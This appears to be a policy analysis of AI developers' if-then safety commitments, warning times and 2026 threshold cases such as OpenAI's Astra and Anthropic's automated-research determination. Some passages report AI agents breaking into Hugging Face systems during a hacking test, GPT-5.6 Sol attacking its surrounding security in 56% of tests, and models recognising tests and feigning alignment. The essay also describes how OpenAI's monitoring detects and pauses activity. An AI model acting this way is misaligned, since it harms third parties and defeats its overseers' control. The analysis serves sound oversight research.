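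A three-month lag is shorter than the 113 days between the coverage date of Anthropic's August report and METR's public review of it. If defenders learned about a new hacking ability only from a review like that, an open model might have the ability before they heard about it. The lag helps defenders only if the developer warns them promptly, as the researchers did with PHP's developers.

### Building safeguards before the alert

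These response times are long, but a company can start work on safeguards before an alert. Anthropic said its early start in 2025 let it refine its protections "before we needed them", and OpenAI also started early by trying out its safeguards on o3. In both cases, most of the slow work was over by the time the company had to decide.

OpenAI later applied this approach to a much faster rise in capability. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models' score on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. The company began planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. This is a sensible response to possible jumps, because the safeguards no longer depend on a test detecting that a model is in the buffer. But some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need, and legitimate users will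 have some requests blocked by mistake.

IFP makes a similar case for security against states. It recommends developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, so that companies don't immediately face the full slowdown in research. But it doubts that companies will do this without help, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

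Developers also have to prepare for the right danger. In May 2025, Anthropic had filters ready for biological weapons but not for chemical ones. If a model had suddenly improved at chemistry, Anthropic could have adapted the method, but it would still have needed new examples, training and tests. Preparation works better for dangers that developers have already studied than for abilities nobody expected.

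The table shows what happens if a company starts putting safeguards in place only when the alert comes. It uses the fourfold buffer from the earlier example, which lasts 7.2 months at tenfold growth a year and about 3.8 months at the faster pace METR measured at Anthropic. The comparison is generous because it assumes the company notices the alert and decides to act immediately. At the fast end of METR's range, even Anthropic's safeguards, which took three months to activate, would have come slightly late.

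| Response | Time needed | With 7.2 months' warning | With 3.8 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run or restrict access | Hours or days | In time | In time |
| Block a new jailbreak with existing filters | Days to weeks | In time | In time |
| Finish and activate protections already under way (Anthropic, 2025) | Just under 3 months | In time | In time by about a month |
| Build automated attacks to test filters (Anthropic, 2026) | 7.5 months | About 10 days late | 3.7 months late |
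| Develop biology safeguards (OpenAI, 2025) | More than a year | At least 5 months late | At least 8 months late |
| Upgrade security across a company (Anthropic's plan) | About 14 months or more | At least 7 months late | At least 10 months late |
| Go from describing a safety level to activating it (Anthropic, 2023–2025) | 20 months | 13 months late | 16 months late |
| Get software fixes onto the slowest systems | More than 2 years | At least 17 months late | At least 20 months late |
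| Secure weights against the most capable states | 2 to 5 years | At least 17 months late | At least 20 months late |
| Gather convincing evidence of alignment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

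## What happened when models reached the thresholds in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a model that was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI delayed a model for the same reason that year, and Anthropic later declared that AI was speeding up its own research enough to meet one of its danger thresholds. OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's declaration both involved thresholds the companies had already published. Anthropic's restriction did not, so it gives some idea of what a company does when its policy leaves the decision open.

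### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, METR had a short period in which to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability had grown far more. In one of Anthropic's exercises, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In AISI's later tests, it became the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, from start to finish.

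A safety buffer would have been of little use. Suppose Anthropic had set an alert threshold at 20 successful Firefox attacks and a danger threshold at 100. Opus 4.6 would have been far below the alert threshold, and the next model well past the danger threshold. Anthropic would have had to test unfinished versions of the next model to catch it between the two thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before Mythos Preview was announced, has no danger threshold for hacking. Restoring the promise to pause from Anthropic's earlier policy would not have covered Mythos Preview unless someone had also defined a threshold for hacking.

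Anthropic kept the model off general sale anyway. Defenders can use such a model to find the same flaws that attackers would, so the company gave access to a group of technology firms and maintainers of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic gave up sales here without any rule forcing it to, which is a reason to trust developers to act on what they find. But a company that restricts a model voluntarily can also lift the restriction whenever it chooses. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether Anthropic had acted soon enough or how long it should withhold the model.

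The restriction also came after the model had the ability, since METR was already testing a version of it in March. The delay mattered little for misuse by customers, who didn't have the model yet, but it mattered more for theft, because limiting who can use a model doesn't protect its weights.

Defenders gained about five months before OpenAI broadly released a model that it rated Critical for hacking, though with safeguards against misuse. That is plenty of time to install a software fix but far too little for the slowest organisations, some of which had left known flaws unfixed for more than two years. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warned that models like Mythos were fundamentally changing cyber security, according to The Decoder.

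### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI had a danger threshold for hacking, called Critical, and a lower level, called High, that partly served as an alert. In December 2025, after its models' scores on hacking exercises had nearly tripled in three months, the company warned that upcoming models might reach High.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that coming models might reach High and plans as though each one could |
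| February 2026 | It releases the first model that it treats as High |
| June 2026 | METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold, and many uses of Astra inside the company remain paused |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
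| September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI gives only the month, February, for its first High model, so between 160 and 187 days passed before it announced that Astra might be Critical. The confirmation came 25 days later. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it grew roughly threefold between the two levels, a little less than the fourfold buffer in the worked example. The company in that example needed ten months' warning, whereas OpenAI had five or six months.

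The true gap could be shorter, because the February model that OpenAI treated as High may not have been High, and Astra may have passed the Critical level before anyone tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same High rating in June as the February model, so the two-level rating alone could not show that the next model might be Critical.

OpenAI reached its first decision on the night of 6 August, after running the decisive tests over the previous few days and consulting experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It told the public the next day. The worked example allowed a month for testing and deciding. OpenAI needed only days because it acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical and gathered the proof afterwards.

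That proof took until September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

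OpenAI's published examples leave some doubt about the rating. One of the two ways a model can meet the Critical definition is by attacking "many" well-protected systems without human help, but the examples involve very few. OpenAI may have relied on unpublished results, or on the other way to meet the definition, which concerns devising new kinds of attack. It may also have rated the model cautiously, which would be reasonable for a model it was about to sell.

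#### What OpenAI stopped

Two events led to the stops that summer, and only one of them was a model reaching a threshold. In the other, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The best-known stop came after the incident, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the pause to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

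The possible Critical rating also led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, start monitoring every use of the model with tools and delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, which is different from slowing its development.

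The two-week pause is weak evidence that if-then commitments work, because the harm in the incident came from models for which the framework did not yet require its strictest safeguards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical and had no part in the incident, so the models responsible were all rated lower.

#### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse by customers, which it had improved with every launch since February, were further along than its protections for its own research. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considered risky, OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests and looked for signs of misuse across several conversations.

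OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and had missed some training and testing in which models used tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still could not run under the new rules. OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first and acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

Under the framework, OpenAI should make significant progress on the protections for Critical by the time a model reaches High. Half a year after the first High model, much of that work remained. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, because "significant progress" is vague.

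In the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

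A harmful action could therefore continue for an hour after the system first detects it. GPT-6.2 Astra later needed just over five hours to break through AISI's hardest network, so an hour's delay would still leave time to interrupt an attack of that length. A model two or three times as fast would leave much less time. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the activity it monitors.

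OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the security systems around them when they got stuck on a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because models increasingly recognise when they are in a test.

#### Did the commitment give enough warning?

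The delay kept a model with dangerous abilities away from customers until OpenAI had better safeguards. OpenAI (2026) then released it as the "most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", but at first limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In this case, the company's tests also gave earlier notice than the public ones, as OpenAI had classed the model as Critical three months before AISI published its striking results.

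OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough only 25 days after the announcement that Astra might be Critical. In 25 days, effective compute would grow about 1.2-fold at a rate of tenfold a year, or 1.4-fold at a rate of hundredfold a year. OpenAI might therefore have had the safeguards ready in time if it had set an alert even slightly below the Critical threshold and tested often enough to notice when a model passed that alert.

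There are reasons not to rely on a response time as short as 25 days. OpenAI had been building safeguards against hacking since at least February, stopped some of its work while it finished them, and decided for itself when they were good enough. The best comparison is the three months Anthropic took to activate its biology protections in 2025, when much of the work was already done.

OpenAI was late to protect Astra during development. The framework requires the Critical safeguards while a company is still building a model at that level, but Astra could already score high enough to cause alarm by the time OpenAI began to tighten its controls. If someone had stolen the weights in July, a pause in August would not have recovered them.

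### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic had early evidence that it might struggle to notice when a model reached this threshold. By February 2026, its models scored so well on most of its tests that the tests could not rule much out, so it relied mainly on a survey of only 16 staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

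Over the next nine months, Anthropic's public position changed several times.

| Date | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| September | The speed-up is at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | That has already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
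| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

Anthropic's risk report, published in August, described its models as of 15 July. The public version was more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

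METR, whose own figure from the private version was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The threshold is a doubling, so "roughly two" means the company is about at the threshold, while "less than two" suggests that it is still some way below.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR estimated overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Whether a company decides it has reached a threshold therefore depends largely on how it handles that uncertainty. OpenAI acted on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. If Anthropic had applied the same standard to its research threshold, its private report would have been enough to trigger it in August, about three months before the company made its determination.

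METR called this an "early warning threshold" and thought the July models had plausibly crossed it while posing little catastrophic risk. In METR's view, models are supposed to cross the threshold before the danger becomes acute, so determining late that a model has crossed it shortens the warning but does not mean that catastrophe is near.

A separate METR review gives less assurance that the risk will stay low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether the models might cause harm of their own accord. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. A sudden gain in ability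 would weaken that reason before the others.

#### The share prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its change of position in the filings for its initial public offering. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Zinner compared the two versions of the passage about acceleration. In the first, Anthropic warned only that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. In the second, it admitted that this had happened before and warned that it might soon meet its threshold.

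In a second amendment eight days later, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, rather than on what it had seen from current models. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, is consistent with the determination despite an apparent conflict, because the card assessed only that model while the filing assessed where the company's research was going. METR (2026) had examined an early version of the model and recorded its views on 23 September. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with easily checked results, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully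 automate AI research.

METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November, almost seven weeks after METR recorded them. By then METR had published its broader assessment, which drew on far more internal information. A reader who relied on tests of a single model would have learned less, and learned it later, than one who could see how quickly the whole series was improving.

Anthropic relies on expectations, so it does not have to wait for test scores, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the expected models or give the size or timing of the acceleration they will bring.

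Anthropic disclosed this in its share prospectus, which is also an odd place for news about a safety commitment. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic had a strong reason to be frank in the prospectus, because investors can bring legal claims if a prospectus misleads them. It is unclear whether a judgement about future models starts the policy's 30-day limit for publishing a new analysis.

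#### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. The plans for this stage in its policy include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for signs of wrongdoing by employees or AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and more systematic checks on whether models are aligned.

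Anthropic had completed some of the preparation, such as the automated attacks on its own biological weapons filters. That work guards against misuse by customers but does little about the risks of letting AI run much of the company's research. The broad security upgrade, which is more relevant to those risks, was not due until July 2027.

The threshold still had useful effects. Anthropic had to produce evidence about its pace of research, and it let METR examine much more than any outsider had seen before. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the risk reports but came to welcome them because they revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Anthropic also made the determination before it had seen a model that met the definition, which OpenAI did not do with Astra.

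The company may have found it easier to declare the threshold met because the new policy removed much of the incentive to avoid such declarations that GovAI had seen in the old one. The new policy may therefore bring earlier warnings, but it also requires the company to do less when it gives one.

Anthropic's models started improving faster in October 2025, thirteen months before the determination, although factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration. The determination came almost four months after the 15 July models. At the pace METR measured, the fourfold buffer in the worked example would have run out in about that time.

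### Is stopping at the threshold how the system should work?

OpenAI presented its response to Astra as a sign that its framework was working. The company said it wrote the framework in 2023, well before its models had such abilities, so that it could identify progress and plan what to do. It compared the steps it took in August with its preparations for biology in 2025.

There is a good case for this view. If-then commitments won support from people who disagreed about AI risk because they require little of developers until a danger is close. A developer that tests a model, finds that it might be too dangerous and holds it back has kept its promise. Anyone who says it should have slowed down months earlier is asking for a different, more demanding promise, which would also have delayed many harmless models.

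The argument is strongest for misuse by customers. OpenAI could discover in August that Astra was dangerous and still have safeguards in place before the public used it in September. Anthropic could do much the same with Mythos Preview in April, although it had no threshold. In both cases, the precaution worked despite a jump in ability between two models because the company controlled the release.

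Stopping after the model exists works less well for dangers inside the company, where theft, or unauthorised action by the model, could do harm before any release. A stop at that point can limit the risk but cannot undo it. OpenAI accepted part of this point in August, when it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, one that covers all stages of training.

Automated research is harder still, because a company cannot make it safe by withholding a product. If Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.2 from every customer, its own researchers could still have used it to build the next model. To stop the acceleration, the company would have to limit that internal use or slow its training, and the November determination committed it to neither.

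Anthropic may still have had some time after its determination. In a forecast quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That would give Anthropic seven or eight months from its determination until Claude leads the research, and about thirteen until near-full automation. If Anthropic's security upgrade finishes on schedule, it would be ready at around the time Claude takes the lead, but protection against the most capable states would still be years away.

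## Can the commitments be changed to leave more time?

A developer's warning time is the size of the safety buffer (B) divided by the speed of progress (g). Within that time, the developer has to reach the next round of tests (T), make a decision (E) and put safeguards in place (R). A reform can therefore widen the buffer, shorten one of the three delays or slow progress itself. A company can make most of these changes alone, but if it slows down and its rivals don't, it falls behind. This is why proposals to slow progress have caused most of the argument since September 2026.

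### Earlier alerts and earlier safeguards

Lowering the alert threshold is the simplest change. The company in the worked example would need a 38-fold buffer to get ten months' warning at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, which is 1.9 times the old one. If progress then returned to its old speed, the same buffer would give 19 months' warning. The safeguards would be ready at least nine months early, and during that time sceptics could question why the company was restricting harmless models.

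Testing during training cuts T from months to days and can detect a model that would otherwise skip the buffer. But as the 100-day run example showed, these tests mainly give a company time to stop.

A company could instead treat each new model as dangerous until shown otherwise. Work on safeguards would no longer wait for a test or a decision, so T and E drop out and the ten months in the example shrink to six. That fits within the 7.2 months a fourfold buffer used to last, but not within the 3.8 months it lasts at the faster pace. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

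This rule becomes harder for companies to follow as models improve. Some tests can only rule danger out, which they do when a model fails them. Once models pass these tests, almost every new model counts as dangerous under the rule. A company that wants to sell those models will be tempted to accept weaker evidence of safety, so someone outside the company should judge the evidence, as METR's template requires.

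Building safeguards by a fixed date removes R from the budget, provided the date comes before the danger. Protection against the most capable states may take two to five years to build, so the only alternative to a fixed date there is a very long halt. The company pays for the safeguards even if the danger comes much later than expected, or never. It can also choose the wrong date, as Anthropic did with the security upgrade that was due eight months after it declared its research threshold met. Tying each deadline to a forecast of the next model's abilities would help, because the deadline would move earlier when progress sped up.

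### Limits on the size of each step

None of these changes affects the speed of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared measure that companies could use to limit that speed. The measure is pretraining loss, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

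A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

**L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2.

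OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be. He warned that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

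Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

This could help with warning time in two ways. Nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will come next, so the limit could still work when a company has no test for that ability. Researchers can also forecast from loss how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So a company could compare a planned training run with the limit before starting it.

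The first limit would have to come soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The curve may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had little held-out data. Yudkowsky pointed out a more basic problem, which is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on a guess about which abilities appear beyond it.

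#### What loss misses

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, as OpenAI's models illustrate. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
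| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In each series, most of the gain came after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An alarm based on loss would have given little warning as models went from failing school mathematics competitions to winning Olympiad gold.

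Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress. At constant loss, scores on Epoch AI's public index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most cut the speed of progress by about half. The 95% interval for the speed under a cap is 35% to 75% of the speed without one.

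Halving the speed would make every buffer last twice as long. A fourfold buffer that lasts about 3.8 months at Anthropic's recent pace would last about 7.6 months, but that would only undo the effect of the acceleration. Ivanov was unsure that his result would carry over to the leading companies, especially once a cap gave them a reason to look for gains elsewhere. Kaplan expected companies to do so, perhaps by training smaller models and then applying more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

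Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to decide whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

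Even if companies report honestly, their published loss figures can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.90 per token. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 30% more tokens, its loss would be 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. A shared test text and a measure that doesn't depend on tokens would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could provide the text fairly easily.

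A cap could also cause a jump later. Researchers would go on finding better training methods while the cap kept them from using those methods to take larger steps. Once the companies raised the cap, or one of them broke it, the next model could use all of those methods at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. Without such a limit, a developer should expect its first model after a cap to advance much further than usual, and should test it as if its buffer were already gone.

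Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the gains after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still favoured the cap as a first standard that companies could tighten later, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. Kaplan preferred to track a general capability score taken after all training, the model's ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but a company can take the first two only once it has a model to test, so those two don't give the early notice that loss does.

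### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and broader measures to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next.

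Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve future models' abilities. Faisal reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

The wait applies to a company's own use of a model in research, which withholding a product would not restrict. It gives the company time to test the model before using it, even if the new abilities arrived in a single jump. How much testing the company can do depends on the length of the wait.

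| Task | Time needed | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that a model might be dangerous (OpenAI, Astra) | A few days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm the danger and finish safeguards already under way (OpenAI, Astra) | 25 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test and decide (worked example) | 1 month | No | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate the pace of research from inside (METR at Anthropic) | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |
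| Activate protections already under way (Anthropic, 2025) | Just under 3 months | No | No | Barely |
| Publish an outside review of a risk report (METR, 2026) | 113 days from the coverage date | No | No | No |
| Put safeguards in place (worked example) | 6 months | No | No | No |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough to notice a serious problem but probably not to solve it. The proposed legal wait would leave time for testing and some last-minute work. Neither wait protects the weights from theft, since the model already exists, or stops the company from using the model for other work.

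The wait also delays superintelligence, but by less than the sum of the waits for each generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. If superintelligence were six generations away, six 60-day waits would add up to almost a year. The delay is shorter than that because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

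According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. If leading models gain about 16.6 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the public index, the public model is five months behind, or less than three at Anthropic's recent pace.

A delay of 126 days is about four months. In the worked example, safeguards arrived 2.8 months late at the old speed, so the delay could close the gap if all of it fell before the danger threshold. At Anthropic's recent speed, safeguards would be more than six months late, and the delay would be too short. The delay is also far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. If delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months, and the two results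 suggest that longer waits produce slightly less delay per day of waiting.

In June, Anthropic asked for an option to pause. Scientific American reported that the request came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw business strategy in such warnings. Anthropic's motive matters less under a law that binds every developer than in a voluntary experiment, because the law would make Anthropic wait too, while in the experiment it could set its own terms, including which models "advance the frontier".

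### Evaluators inside the companies

Caps and waits depend on someone checking that developers follow them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much AI research is automated, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access of this kind. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

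These evaluators mainly shorten the delay between a company learning something and anyone else learning it. Because they are already inside the company, they could read the data within days instead of waiting months for a risk report and its review. They could also challenge a company that was slow to recognise a jump, and look at models that it uses only internally. The measures of how AI research is changing might give earlier notice than benchmark scores.

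The evaluators' job would be harder with a cap on loss. Larsen and colleagues thought auditors would have to read the training code and data, and possibly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A handful of people could not do this quickly for every new model.

Evaluators can't do much about R. If a laboratory trial takes eight weeks or a secure data centre takes three years, better access won't shorten either. Evaluators also can't warn the public about evidence they aren't allowed to publish, such as the parts of METR's study that Anthropic redacted. Unless a law gives a regulator the power to act on their findings, the company still decides whether to stop.

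### Did Anthropic abandon if-then commitments?

Anthropic also tried to address the shortage of time when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It replaced a promise to pause with regular risk reports and a dated roadmap for safeguards. The company was trying to start R early instead of relying on its ability to stop.

Supporters defend the change partly on grounds of honesty, because it gives Anthropic less reason than the old policy did to delay declaring a threshold met. They also argue that political will to slow AI has been much weaker than they hoped in 2023, so a promise to pause while other companies continued had become unrealistic. They say the general practice of testing for dangers and adding matching safeguards has changed how companies behave, and they see parts of it in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

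Critics say the policy is no longer an if-then commitment, since it did not require Anthropic to stop anything when the company met its threshold in November. Some also consider the whole approach a poor use of several years. They would have put the effort into legal liability for harm, licences or limits on data centres, and telling politicians directly about the danger. In their view, nobody has worked out how a capability test could trigger a legal duty. Supporters reply that explicit attempts to slow AI have achieved even less.

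The new policy has a better "if" for warning time but a weaker "then". A company could strengthen the "then" while keeping the better "if" by attaching a consequence to its own deadlines. For example, Anthropic could promise that if it met the research threshold before finishing its security upgrade, it would not use stronger models in research until the upgrade was done. After the November declaration, that would have meant waiting about eight months instead of 14 days. The longer wait would have been much more expensive, and Anthropic would have been reluctant to accept it without similar promises from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

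### Honouring the triggers of the past

Another proposal is meant to address the complaint that companies move their thresholds as models approach them. Under "retroactive" if-then commitments, developers would consider what triggers people would have set several years ago and act as if they had agreed to those triggers then. Someone writing in 2020 might well have called for a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both in tests, or come close. Companies would therefore pause now, at least until safety researchers agreed on suitable safeguards and the companies had put them in place.

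This removes T and E, since the trigger has already gone off, and a near miss would also count. The reasoning is that a developer should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty, and that people easily get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them.

Nobody signed these promises. Anyone can now choose a trigger that they know models have met, but people in 2020 might have chosen badly, or named abilities that turned out to be harmless, like those of the Go programs. The condition for ending the pause is also weak, because safety researchers may never agree.

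A narrower version would avoid some of this by using promises companies actually made, such as the rules for stopping development in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2023 frameworks. An outside evaluator could report what the company's earlier rules would have required for each new model. The company could still explain why it changed them, but readers would see how much the change mattered.

### The case for stopping first

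Some critics think all of these reforms come too late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If the driver doesn't know where the edge is, slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 isn't enough, and Häggström thought the 14-day wait was closer to slowing to 85. On this view, a threshold offers little protection when nobody knows where the danger begins or how large the next jump will be, and only a halt that takes effect before the dangerous model exists would be safe.

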